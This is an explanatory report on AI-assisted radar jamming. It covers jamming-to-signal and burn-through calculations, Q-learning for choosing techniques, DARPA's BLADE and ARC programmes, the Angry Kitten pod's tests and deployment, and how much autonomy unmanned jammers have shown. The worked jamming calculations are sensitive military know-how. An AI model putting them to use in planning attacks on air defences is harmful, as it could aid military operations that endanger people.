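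J/S = (4π × Pⱼ × Gⱼ × R²) / (Pᵣ × Gᵣ × σ)

Pⱼ and Pᵣ are the transmitter powers of the jammer and the radar. Gⱼ and Gᵣ are their antenna gains, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates energy in one direction. R is the distance between the aircraft and the radar, and σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how much energy it reflects back. The formula assumes all the jamming falls inside the radar's receiving band.

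Distance appears as R² because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance and the jamming only with the square. *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this model. If the aircraft halves its distance to the radar, the jamming there becomes 4 times as strong and the echo 16 times, so the ratio of jamming to echo falls to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB.

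Suppose the radar transmits 100 kilowatts with an antenna gain of 10,000, the pod transmits 100 watts with a gain of 10, and the aircraft has a radar cross-section of 1 square metre. The pod spreads its noise over a band 100 times as wide as the receiver's, so only a hundredth of the noise falls within the receiver's band. At 20 kilometres, the jamming is about 50 times as strong as the echo. This ratio falls to about 13 at 10 kilometres and about 3 at 5 kilometres. If the radar can pick out an echo once the ratio drops below 10, the noise stops protecting the aircraft at about 9 kilometres, which is called the burn-through range. An aircraft that reflected a tenth as much energy would have ten times the ratio at every distance.

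When an unmanned aircraft protects others, its flight path matters as much as its pod's choice of jamming technique. The pod can move closer to the radar while the strike aircraft stay where they are, which strengthens the jamming without strengthening their echoes. Halving the pod's distance quadruples the jamming-to-echo ratio, provided the radar's antenna is equally sensitive in the pod's direction. It usually isn't when the beam points at a strike aircraft in a different direction. In Cai and colleagues' model, a jammer affects the radar only if it lies within a set angle of the line to the target.

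### Table, model or trial

Choosing from a lookup table takes almost no computing, and engineers can check every entry in advance. Vedula and colleagues describe "adaptive" systems that add a decision tree to the table. These accept a partial match when, for example, damage to the radar's antenna has altered its signal, but engineers still have to anticipate the variations. L3Harris (2026), a manufacturer, announced that unmanned aircraft had responded to threats in a flight test "without human intervention". A pod with a table can also act without a person, so that phrase alone does not show how the aircraft chose the response.

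Software can instead choose by optimisation. It uses equations describing the radar's behaviour to predict the result of each technique, then transmits the best one. The prediction can allow for uncertainty about the radar's identity. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of radar A at 70% and radar B at 30%. Noise works against A 60% of the time and against B 50% of the time, while false targets work 80% and 10% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 for noise and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 for false targets. If the classifier's confidence in A drops to 60%, noise becomes the better choice, at 0.56 against 0.52. Errors in the classifier's probabilities can therefore lead the software to choose the wrong technique, as can equations that describe the radar badly.

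Searching through many options may take too long in flight. Cai and colleagues faced a similar problem when placing radars to cover as much as possible of a 20-by-120-kilometre area despite enemy jamming. A single calculation of coverage originally took about 15 seconds. They compared evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the best, with a network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. In numerical experiments, the network achieved comparable coverage about 7,000 times faster.

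### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning needs no equations for the radar. The state is the information on which the software bases its choice, such as "the radar is tracking the aircraft from 20 kilometres". The action is the technique it transmits, and r is the reward. For each combination of state and action, the software stores a value Q, its current estimate of the reward. After each attempt, it updates that value:

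Q_new = Q + a(r − Q)

The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose a = 0.2 and noise against a tracking radar has Q = 0.5. The pod transmits noise, the radar stops tracking, and the engineers' scoring rule gives r = 1. The new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the next attempt fails and r = 0, the value drops to 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48. Over many attempts, Q fluctuates around the share of attempts that succeed, with the most recent results counting most.

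The software usually picks the action with the highest Q, but it must sometimes try another, or it would never discover a better one. Doing so in flight could lead to the loss of the aircraft. A pod with 5 techniques and 12 states has 60 values to learn, and at this learning rate a value that starts at 0.5 needs eight successes in a row to pass 0.9. Engineers can run the hundreds of attempts this requires in a simulator, so the pod need not learn on board.

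A technique may also pay off later. Noise might fail to stop the tracking but push the radar onto a frequency where false targets work well. To account for this, the update replaces r with

r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. If the immediate reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the best option in the next state has Q = 0.8, the software treats the attempt as worth 0.72. Programmers call this Q-learning. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead, which makes it a deep Q-network.

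### Judging success from the radar's behaviour

In flight, the pod can't check directly whether the opponent's radar has lost its target, as software can in a simulator. It has to infer success from changes in the radar's transmissions, and each change has more than one explanation.

| What the pod observes | If the jamming worked | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The radar falls silent | The crew gave up using it | The crew switched it off for another reason, or is waiting for the aircraft to come closer |
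| It goes from tracking back to searching | It lost the aircraft | Another radar has taken over the tracking |
| It changes frequency | Noise covered the old frequency | It changes frequency routinely |
| It keeps tracking in the pod's direction | It is following a false target on the same bearing | It is still following the aircraft |

A radar's silence is weak evidence that a jamming technique worked, because crews can choose to go silent, as North Vietnamese crews did when they kept the Fan Song radar powered but silent until aircraft were in range. Suppose a technique works in half of all attempts, and the radar falls silent after 60% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, silence follows 30 successes and 15 failures, so it indicates success two times in three. If crews learn to go silent after 60% of the failures as well, silence follows 30 successes and 30 failures,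 and it no longer indicates whether the technique worked.

A scoring rule that gave r = 1 for every silence would raise Q each time, even for a technique that had no effect, and the pod would then choose that technique more often. Engineers could make the rule more cautious by setting r to the estimated chance of success. With r = 0.67 instead of 1, the first update would move Q from 0.5 to only about 0.53. But engineers would still need a good estimate of how often crews go silent for other reasons, and the data for that estimate come from the opponent.

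The pod has to pause its jamming to listen, and a change in the radar's behavior after a pause may have nothing to do with the jamming. To judge whether the jamming worked, the pod can compare several signs, such as the radar's mode, frequency and beam direction, or wait to see whether tracking resumes. Waiting gives better evidence but allows a radar that is still tracking more time to guide a missile.

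### Studies of learned jamming and resistance to it

A radar that learns to resist jamming has an advantage over a learning jammer, because the radar can measure the interference in its own receiver. Wang and colleagues use this advantage in a design whose classifier first identifies the jamming as noise, a single false target or a cluster of false targets. A deep Q-network then selects the radar's next waveform. Against noise jamming, the network's reward is 30 if the new frequency band is free of jamming and −100 if the jamming covers it completely. If the bands partly overlap, the reward is the ratio of the echo to the combined interference and noise.

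The modelled jammer switches among three types of jamming in a repeating order, forwards and then backwards, or at random. Wang and colleagues report that their classifier improved overall accuracy by 1.41% to 14.51% over three other classifiers. For choosing waveforms, they compared a deep Q-network with SARSA, an older form of reinforcement learning that updates its values using the action it takes next. The deep Q-network's rewards settled faster, and its choices were more stable. The jammer follows a schedule and does not learn, so these tests don't show how the radar would perform against an opponent that adapts to it.

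The jammer in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, by Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), learns in a simple way. It attacks a simulated drone's radio link, which hops among 16 channels. The jammer counts how often the drone switches from each channel to each of the others, and uses those counts to estimate the next channel. Vedula and colleagues give predicting an opponent's frequency hops as a simple example of cognitive electronic warfare.

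The drone has its own deep Q-network, which chooses the next channel based on a state that includes the current one. A choice succeeds when the jammer is on a different channel. After training, the drone hopped almost uniformly at random, so its past hops are useless for predicting the next one. A jammer that picks one of 16 channels at random hits the right one about 6% of the time. Adding enough redundant data to correct one or two errors per coded block also greatly reduced message loss.

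Grekhov and colleagues argue that conventional frequency hopping is vulnerable to a learning jammer, even when it uses truly random numbers. Yet their network learned to hop almost at random, which a random-number generator can do without training. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a learning jammer can exploit a pattern more than the claim that a drone needs machine learning to avoid one.

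Neither study was a flight test, and in both the model supplied the quantities that determined the reward. A real drone could at least receive a report from its ground station of which messages had arrived. A jammer targeting the drone would have no such report and would have to estimate its effect from changes in the drone's behaviour.

### BLADE, ARC and REAM

DARPA funded research on learned jamming in two programmes that AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, calls sister programmes. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* dates the older one, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), to 2010. It targeted radio links. According to DARPA's *BLADE*, the software was meant to characterise new radio threats, create countermeasures in the field and use observable changes in the threat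 to assess the damage. DARPA lists the programme as complete.

*Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (RF Globalnet, 2016), the contractor's announcement, describes a flight test of BLADE on a crewed aircraft. Engineers from Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew for several hours at a government test site in a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engine aeroplane, and ran the learning software on a Raytheon electronic warfare system. The test signals came from military radios, mobile phones and specialised datalinks. Lockheed Martin said that the system sensed, characterised and jammed adaptive radio links while more than 25 people from government organisations watched, and that it worked in "minutes, not months". The company gave no success rate and did not say what the engineers on board had to do. The trial is evidence that such software could jam test signals from the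 air, but it does not show how well the software would work against an enemy.

DARPA briefed companies on its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme in July 2012, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) reported. DARPA wanted software that could isolate an unknown radar's signal among others, work out what threat the radar posed, create and transmit a countermeasure, and then judge from the radar's observable behaviour how well the countermeasure had worked. The last task is the problem of inferring success described above, which DARPA set as a goal without claiming to have solved it.

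ARC's documented successes were in the laboratory. BAE Systems, a contractor, said in Mönch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* that it had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, where the simulated threat reacts to the jamming. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) records that in fiscal year 2016 the programme put its main algorithms on existing electronic warfare systems, and that prototypes then operated "effectively" against unexpected or ambiguous radar signals in a laboratory that connected real equipment to emulated radars. Vedula and colleagues warn that a learning system may learn the quirks of test equipment instead of the features of real threats, so success in the laboratory may not carry over to the field.

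The budget document for 2017 listed preparations for flight demonstrations. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) still listed open-air testing as planned for that fiscal year and gave no results. Funding fell from $19.5 million in fiscal 2017 to $4.2 million in 2018 and to nothing in 2019, which the agency attributed to "program completion and transition to Air Force, Marine Corps, and Navy". In a transition, DARPA hands technology to the armed services, which still have to build it into their aircraft and test it.

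Sources also disagree about how to classify the two programmes. Lockheed Martin called BLADE a cognitive system that learns, but Vedula and colleagues list both BLADE and ARC as adaptive. They reserve "cognitive" for systems that can retrain or learn during use. Based on work from 2021, they judged that nobody had yet fielded cognitive algorithms or trained them on significant real-world data.

The Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures programme (REAM) aimed to bring machine learning to the crewed EA-18G Growler. Aviation Today reported in 2018 that Northrop Grumman was developing algorithms to counter unknown or agile radars, with a target of moving them to the fleet around 2025. This was only a plan, so it is not evidence that Growlers now choose their jamming this way.

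## Who updates the pod: laboratories, operators or the software itself

Threat libraries and trained models both go out of date when an opponent changes its radars. In the US Air Force, laboratories on the ground have usually made the updates. Tests of a jamming pod named Angry Kitten have moved this work closer to the aircraft. Engineers have rewritten the pod's files overnight, worked on sending updates by satellite, and changed its jamming techniques while on board the aircraft. A pod could also revise its own software in flight, but the official accounts of Angry Kitten's tests don't describe it doing so.

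| Arrangement | Who decides on a change | How fast | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory rewrites the library | A reprogramming centre and the responsible command; a commander chooses what to load | 24 hours as an emergency goal, often months in practice | Laboratory test, plus a flight test if required |
| Engineers update it between flights | Programmers and the test team | Overnight | Laboratory test of the original files; the next day's flight for the changes |
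| Updates arrive by satellite | Programmers on the ground | Between flights, without the usual delay of several days | Press accounts describe none |
| Engineers on board change techniques | The engineers, using reports from the test range | During the flight | Press accounts describe none; the engineers watch the effect |
| The software adapts itself | The software, within limits that engineers set beforehand | Seconds, as a design goal | Engineers can test the starting model and the learning method, but not every later version |

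### The laboratory cycle

The Air Force stores a pod's threat library and response settings in a mission data file. A separate program, the operational flight program, runs the equipment. *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the Department of the Air Force's manual on the subject, sets out how both may change. The process starts when intelligence analysts notice that a radar has changed, a computer flags unusual measurements, or aircrew report an equipment problem. A reprogramming centre then works out how the change affects each system. The centre and the responsible command may decide to do nothing, change the crews' tactics, rewrite the software, or modify or replace the hardware.

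The centre must test any rewritten file in a laboratory, on real equipment or by simulation or analysis. It flight-tests the file only "if required". The command then authorises units to load the file but does not order them to. A commander makes the final decision, advised by an electronic warfare officer.

In an emergency, the centre works around the clock and aims to release the change within 24 hours of confirming that it is needed. The goal for urgent changes is 72 hours. Emergency files can go out before anyone has checked that they work with the equipment that loads them onto the aircraft, but the manual does not exempt them from the laboratory test.

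Ordinary updates take far longer. Experts told Vedula and colleagues that writing a mission data file takes six months on average and a week at best, and that testing an F-16 update takes 12 months on average and nine months at best. The nine-month figure seems inconsistent with the manual's 24-hour goal, probably because the experts were thinking of full flight testing, which the manual doesn't always require. All these figures are the experts' estimates, because the RAND team did not time the process.

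The acceptable delay depends on the opponent. Vedula and colleagues judged that a delay of a year or more could be acceptable for simple radars that change slowly in peacetime. Against radars that change their waveforms during combat, the Air Force would need new information within a few minutes at most. JED's *The Need for Speed* (2026), a trade journal article, claims that Chinese electronic warfare systems already adapt to American waveforms faster than American forces can distribute new libraries. It attributes this claim to threat briefings that outsiders can't check.

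One way to save time is to do less checking and tell commanders the risks. Aronson (2023) reports in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* that the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which reprograms Air Force equipment, has tried this at exercises. Its engineers use a "risk matrix" to describe the risk of using a quickly written file, and commanders consider that risk when deciding how to use the file.

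### From research testbed to training jammer

Angry Kitten began as an attempt to avoid this cycle altogether. Eric Tegler, an aviation journalist, says the work began at the Georgia Tech Research Institute in 2010. By August 2013, when the institute published *Electronic Warfare Development Targets Fully Adaptive Threat Response Technology*, its researchers had built a prototype jammer and a test bed that imitated hostile radars, so they could try out software without flying. The institute funded the project itself.

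According to the article, the jammer was meant to choose the best of its existing techniques, judge whether the jamming worked, and switch techniques if it didn't. The researchers were also investigating learning algorithms that would let it respond to radar methods it had not encountered before. Stan Sutphin, who led the team, wanted the jammer to analyse signals and adapt within seconds. He said it would have to work autonomously "because there's no time for human input". His team was still developing the machine-learning software, and the article reports no results from it.

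The pod that entered service was built for training. In 2013 the Air Force's aggressor squadrons, which play the enemy in exercises, needed better jammers. According to a Navy account on DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, the Air Force asked Navy engineers at Point Mugu in California to build Georgia Tech's technology into a pod. They used the shell of the ALQ-167, an older training jammer. The pod first flew in 2017. Its antenna covers later cracked during high-speed flights, and the Air Force grounded every pod, fearing that fragments would damage the engines. The engineers redesigned the covers, and the pods were flying again within months.

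The Navy's design for the pod centres on its Technique Description Language, which programmers use to write jamming techniques. The pod carries out these techniques using dedicated circuits for work that needs speed and software for complicated decisions. A technique for drawing a tracking radar off an aircraft could, for example, specify how fast the delay of the false echo grows and how far to shift its frequency. The Navy's programmers can change such instructions themselves, without waiting for the contractor to alter its code. They can update the pod's response to a new radar tactic in days, where a contract change would take months.

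Because of this, the Air Force wanted to know whether the pod, a training jammer built to imitate an enemy, could also be used against one. Air Combat Command recommended converting four pods for combat.

### Overnight updates at China Lake

In April 2022 a test team assessed the combat version at China Lake, a Navy test range in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which paid for the assessment, says programmers had prepared the mission data files beforehand and checked them in laboratories at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. The techniques had been evaluated for many months. During the two-week test, engineers at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada rewrote the files overnight to correct weaknesses they saw that day. The next day's flights showed whether the changes had helped.

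It is less clear whether a laboratory also checked the overnight changes. Breaking Defense's *Angry Kitten electronic attack pod bares its claws during Air Force tests* (2022) states that the engineers at Nellis wrote the updates and that Robins then validated them. The laboratory's release mentions Robins only for the files prepared before the flights. If the release is right, the flights may have been the first real test of each change. That is reasonable on a range, where a failed technique wastes a test point, but in combat it could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

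The test director, Stephen Graham, said that programmers used the language to design techniques against threats with known radio signatures. The assessment therefore shows that people could quickly improve the pod's response to known radars, but not that the pod could deal with an unknown one. Keith Kirk, who managed the experiment, called the pod a system for fighter aircraft, so these flights aren't evidence about unmanned aircraft either.

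### The MQ-9A trials and the 30 sorties

A year later, the 556th Test and Evaluation Squadron flight-tested Angry Kitten on the MQ-9A Reaper, a large propeller-driven drone, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from 10 to 28 April 2023. Heflin (2023) explains in *53rd Wing tests Angry Kitten Pod on MQ-9* that the purpose was to prove that a Reaper could carry out electronic attack at all. The squadron's commander, Michael Chmielewski, saw endurance as the main advantage, since a Reaper could add "15 hours of persistent noise" to an operation. Heflin doesn't give the number of flights, describe how well the jamming worked, say who selected the techniques or mention machine learning.

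Press accounts often attribute 30 sorties to these trials. Military Embedded Systems' *Angry Kitten EW system gets thorough workout by U.S. Air Force* (2023) reports an assessment of "30 sorties over two weeks in April 2023" and places it at Creech, on the MQ-9A. Georgia Tech's news page carries the same text, so it does not independently confirm the report.

The 30 sorties cannot have been part of the Creech trials, because Breaking Defense reported them in August 2022, eight months before those trials began. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes them to the assessment that ended at China Lake, which Tegler dates to April 2022. The laboratory's release gives the month but not the year, which may be why the two tests were confused. Some of the sorties may have taken place outside China Lake, since Breaking Defense describes them as "including final tests at China Lake".

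The merged account mistakenly credits the Reaper with a fighter pod's test record, so a reader could conclude that an unmanned aircraft had flown 30 sorties with nightly reprogramming. The official record for Creech supports only a first round of ground and flight tests.

### Engineers on board and updates by satellite

The Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve test centre in Tucson had meanwhile adopted the pod to fill a gap left by delays to a newer jammer. It tested the pod on F-16 fighters and A-10 attack aircraft at an exercise in Alaska in May 2023. Rosenberg reported in *ALQ-167 Angry Kitten electronic warfare pod in testing on C-130s* that by March 2025 the centre had finished the F-16 tests and moved on to the C-130, a transport aircraft.

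A C-130 has room for engineers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130*, the centre explained that engineers on the C-130 could change techniques during the mission, whereas the F-16s had flown with files written in advance. Chris Culver, an engineer on the tests, said the engineers sent updates to the pod and saw the effect in real time. They relied on feedback from range control, the staff who run the test range and its simulated threats.

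Over hostile territory, the engineers would have no such feedback and would face the same ambiguities as a pod's software. Sending a change quickly would still be useful, but they would often not know whether it had helped. With an unmanned aircraft, they would also depend on the radio link.

The later tests included a satellite link for delivering updates. In April 2026 the centre described an exercise in which a rescue squadron flew the pod on an HC-130J, the search-and-rescue version of the aircraft, against simulated threats on ships and on land. An assessment the year before had rated the pod "potentially effective and suitable" for the aircraft. Alongside these flights, the centre worked on a satellite system that can carry new jamming techniques. Trevithick (2026), in *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates*, quotes the centre's claim that the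 link cuts a process of several days to "near-real-time between sorties".

That wording covers both developing a technique and distributing it. A faster link can speed up distribution, but engineers still have to recognise the problem and write the new technique. Trevithick, of the news site TWZ (formerly The War Zone), adds that the equipment may not fit on smaller jets. He suggests that an aircraft with a satellite link could pass updates to others nearby. So far, the arrangement appears to exist only on the HC-130J, a crewed aircraft.

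### F-16s in the operation against Iran

Angry Kitten moved from test ranges to operational deployment in February 2026. TWZ's *F-16s Heading To Middle East Equipped With Angry Kitten Electronic Warfare Pods* reported that 12 F-16CJs of the South Carolina Air National Guard landed in the Azores on 17 February and left the next day, each with a pod under its fuselage. These fighters specialise in attacking air defences. The US military later released photographs of an F-16 carrying the pod on a mission in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran.

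Sources differ on whether this amounts to use in combat. Trevithick reports as fact that the pod "made its combat debut" on the F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine infers from a photograph dated 14 March that it "may have been used in combat for the first time". In its 31 March account, the Navy still describes the pod as "headed to contested airspace". The photographs are good evidence that F-16s carried the pod on missions, but they can't show whether it transmitted, which techniques it used or whether any Iranian radar lost its target. Each F-16 had a pilot, so even a confirmed success would be weak evidence about jamming from unmanned aircraft.

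### Press descriptions and the official record

Journalists have called Angry Kitten a machine-learning pod for more than a decade. When Georgia Tech's team received an award for it, C4ISRNET's *Angry Kitten next generation electronic warfare capability* (2015) said that the system "includes cognitive learning algorithms". The Defense Post (2021) described its software as machine-learning, citing 2013 remarks in which Sutphin was describing work in progress. Breaking Defense repeated Georgia Tech's description in 2022, in the same article that reported programmers rewriting the files every night. As the F-16s crossed the Atlantic, MilitaryLeak's *F-16CJ Vipers Deploy to Middle East with Angry Kitten ALQ-167 Electronic Countermeasures* (2026) claimed that the pod adapts by machine learning without direct human input.

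The official accounts of China Lake and Creech don't mention machine learning, and neither does the Navy's history of the pod. In all the updates they describe, people make the changes. Scott (2023) reports in *Angry Kitten EA Pod Completes Initial Integration on MQ-9A* that Georgia Tech built the original as a testbed for artificial intelligence and machine learning, and that it "subsequently evolved" into a training tool. The press seems to have applied the description of the testbed to the pod, which is the most likely reason its accounts differ from the official ones.

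The armed forces wouldn't necessarily announce a learning function, so some doubt remains. Tegler speculates that the Air Force stressed the training role to draw attention away from the pod's wider potential. He also quotes a Georgia Tech engineer who was using Angry Kitten systems in a separate project on networked listening, partly to develop machine-learning aids for commanders. But none of this shows that the pods flown at Creech or over Iran changed their own techniques, and the Navy's account is enough to explain how they stay up to date.

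### What on-board learning would add

On-board learning would let a pod respond to a new radar signal before any engineer had seen it, without a working link or a return to base. In principle, this could meet Vedula and colleagues' target of seconds to minutes.

The first difficulty is a lack of labelled examples. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second gives the pod 60,000 pulses in a minute, but they may all be in one mode and seen from almost the same direction, so the pod learns little about how the radar behaves at other times. No one is on board to label the signals correctly. If the software trains on its own guesses, it treats its mistakes as correct examples, and an opponent could transmit signals to mislead it.

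Breaking Defense notes that a single pod might not pick up an unfamiliar signal often enough to analyse it. Joshua Koslov, who commanded the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, told the publication that pods making such decisions for themselves were "still a few years away". For now, he preferred to send the recordings to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the largest group of specialists could work on them. They can compare recordings from many aircraft and test a new model before anyone flies with it.

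A model can also lose old knowledge as it learns, because the same parameters serve both old and new knowledge. Suppose a classifier has two weights, which start at 1 and 0. It multiplies each of two scaled measurements of a signal by its own weight, adds the results, and labels the signal hostile if the total is above zero.

| Signal | Measurements | Score at first | Score after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
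| Known hostile radar | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Known civil radar | −1 and 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| New hostile radar | −0.5 and 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

At first the classifier classifies both known radars correctly but misses the new one. A simple learning rule corrects this by adding the new signal's measurements to the weights, which become 0.5 and 1. The classifier now recognises the new radar, but it also labels the civil radar hostile. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Weights of 1 and 0.75 would classify all three correctly, but the rule used only the new signal.

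Large networks have many more parameters and can often learn a new signal with less damage to their recognition of old ones, but the problem remains. A common remedy is to mix stored examples of old signals into the training. This takes memory and computing time. It would also put recordings of secret signals on an aircraft that the enemy might shoot down and recover.

The third drawback is that a model that learns in flight is no longer the one the laboratory tested. The Air Force's process depends on known versions. A centre tests a file, a commander chooses it, and the unit reports when its aircraft have loaded it. If four drones took off with the same learning model and met different radars, they could return with four different, untested models. Engineers could have the pod check each change against a stored set of signals and reject changes that made the model worse, but this would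 test the model only on those signals.

### A fixed model that changes its response

A pod can adapt without learning in this sense. A model with frozen parameters still gives different outputs for different inputs, and the software can keep a temporary record of events during the flight.

Take the earlier example of a pod that puts the chance of facing radar A at 70% and radar B at 30%, and therefore prefers false targets to noise. Suppose it transmits them and the radar keeps tracking. A failure is unlikely against A, at 20%, and very likely against B, at 90%. The software can therefore revise its estimate:

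chance of A after the failure = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.34

Noise works nearly as well against B as against A. With the probability of A at only 34%, noise has a 53% chance of success and false targets have a 34% chance, so the pod switches to noise. It changes its response within seconds without altering any of the numbers that the engineers tested. It updates only its estimate for this encounter, which it can discard after landing. The calculation assumes that the pod recognised the failure correctly.

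This kind of pod is much easier to test. If engineers give it the same signals in the same order, with any random choices fixed, it will respond the same way each time. They can also list every technique it could select. Its weakness is that it is limited to those techniques and to the radar types it can already recognize.

Georgia Tech's first aim in 2013 was to switch among existing techniques according to their effect, which would need only a fixed model. Its second was to work out a response to unfamiliar radar methods, which could require the model itself to change. The two can look the same from outside the aircraft because in both cases the pod tries one technique, drops it and tries another. Engineers would have to compare the pod's parameters before take-off and after landing to tell which had happened.

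## How much tested unmanned systems have done without a person

In published tests, software on unmanned aircraft has detected and identified emitters and changed the aircraft's course without a person's help. Unmanned aircraft have also jammed radars and other emitters in trials, but public accounts of those trials leave open whether a person or software chose the jamming technique and started the transmission. Companies use "autonomous" for any part of a mission, so grading each part separately is more useful.

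### Grading each function

A jamming mission involves six functions: detecting a signal, identifying its emitter, choosing a technique, starting to transmit, moving the aircraft, and tasking other aircraft (giving them new routes or jobs). A person can perform each function, or software can perform it with human approval (a person must agree first) or under human supervision (a person watches and can stop it).

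Companies often announce that software acted "without human intervention", but a person may still have been supervising it without stepping in. In the table, "software" means that software did the work but the sources don't establish whether anyone was supervising it. "Not disclosed" means that the sources don't establish who or what did the work.

| System and event | Detecting | Identifying | Choosing a technique | Starting to transmit | Moving the aircraft | Tasking other aircraft |
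|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small British jamming drones, trial in 2020 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; drones jammed | Person | Not disclosed |
| US Army's MFEW-AL pod, test on a crewed aircraft in 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Probably a person | Person | Not disclosed |
| XQ-58A Valkyrie drone, US Marine Corps test announced in 2024 | Software | Software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; drone jammed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
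| L3Harris and Shield AI, simulation in February 2026 | Software | Software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; no jamming reported | Software | Not disclosed |
| L3Harris drones, US Army experiment announced in April 2026 | Software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; drones jammed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| L3Harris and Shield AI, flight test announced in July 2026 | Software | Software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; no jamming reported | Software | Software |
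| BAE Systems' modular pod, tests announced in February 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Turkish ANTIDOT pods, naval exercise | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; pods jammed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| British StormShroud drone, as described | Software | Software | Software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
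| Helsing's CA-1EA, as planned | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Software under human supervision | Not disclosed |

The table lists no system in which software starts the transmission. StormShroud is the only one listed as having software that chooses the technique, and that entry is based on a description of the equipment, not a test.

### L3Harris and Shield AI

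L3Harris and Shield AI make the broadest claims of autonomy. Shield AI is an American company whose Hivemind software flies unmanned aircraft. L3Harris contributes Distributed Spectrum Collaboration and Operations (DiSCO), a network that combines detections from many receivers into one picture of the emitters in an area.

DiSCO began as an aid to human commanders. At Talisman Sabre 2025, a US-Australian exercise, an aircraft and two unmanned boats listened for ships' radars and streamed the data to DiSCO. L3Harris (2025) reports that the exercise commander used the resulting information, but the company describes only detection and does not mention jamming.

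In February 2026 the two companies connected DiSCO to Hivemind in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real equipment responds to computer-generated conditions. L3Harris (2026) said in March that DiSCO gathered and analysed threat data from several unmanned aircraft, and that aircraft running Hivemind used the results to find safe zones and manoeuvre through the mission. The simulation included Green Wolf, an L3Harris drone that carries jamming equipment, but the company didn't report that the drone jammed anything. Tests with real emitters were still to come.

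A separate demonstration did include jamming. L3Harris (2026) announced on 14 April that several drones had carried its Deceptor payload, a compact device for listening and jamming, in a US Army experiment. The system detected and located radio-frequency threats, combined data from several sensors and "executed RF jamming to neutralize those threats". The company called the capability autonomous and the sensing and jamming "AI-enabled". It didn't say whether an operator picked the targets, chose the jamming technique or gave the command to transmit. Lauren Barnes, the head of the business responsible, said the aim was to "reduce operator burden", which suggests that operators still did some of the work.

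The flight test of DiSCO with Hivemind followed on a live range, and L3Harris announced it on 16 July. Several unmanned aircraft carried Deceptor, and Hivemind ran on a Green Wolf. In the company's summary, the aircraft "detected, analyzed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention". According to its more detailed description, an aircraft sensed and characterised unknown threats and shared the data through DiSCO, and Hivemind then responded by rerouting the trailing unmanned aircraft through a safe zone.

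Rerouting doesn't require jamming. In the simplest version, the software draws a circle around each radar it has located and plans a path that stays outside. Suppose a drone has to reach a point 100 kilometres away, with a radar exactly halfway along the straight route and a danger zone extending 20 kilometres from the radar in every direction. The shortest safe path runs straight to the edge of the circle, follows the edge for about 16 kilometres and then runs straight to the destination. It is 108 kilometres long, 8 more than the direct route. L3Harris has not published Hivemind's method, which may also consider terrain, fuel and the angle from which a radar sees the aircraft.

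If the software mistakes a harmless signal for a threat, rerouting the drone wastes some fuel and time, but jamming the signal would disrupt someone else's equipment and give away the drone's position. A successful test of rerouting is therefore little evidence that the software can be trusted to start jamming. The Green Wolf in the July test was equipped for electronic attack, but L3Harris doesn't report that it used the equipment or that software made that decision.

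Some press coverage claimed more than the company did. *L3Harris ve Shield AI güçlerini birleştirdi*, an article in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim, claims that the software selected the most effective jamming technique by itself and carried out an electronic attack without waiting for an operator's command. The article cites no source for this beyond the two companies' test. The most likely explanation is that its writer took "responded" to mean "jammed".

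L3Harris showed Deceptor again at the Army's Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin, California, but gave no results for it in its announcement of 18 August (L3Harris, 2026).

### The Valkyrie's jamming payload

The XQ-58A Valkyrie is a jet-powered drone made by the American company Kratos. JED (2024) reported that, in a test for the US Marine Corps, it flew with two crewed F-35 fighters and carried a jamming payload from Northrop Grumman. The payload "autonomously detected, identified and geolocated" several targets, sent their coordinates to other aircraft and "successfully presented" electronic attack effects against multiple emitters.

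"Autonomously" clearly applies to detecting, identifying and locating, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the jamming, which comes two clauses later in the same sentence. Seapower (2024) printed almost the same words, so its article isn't independent evidence. The test is still better evidence of jamming than the July flight of Green Wolf, because Kratos reported an effect on emitters and not just a change of route.

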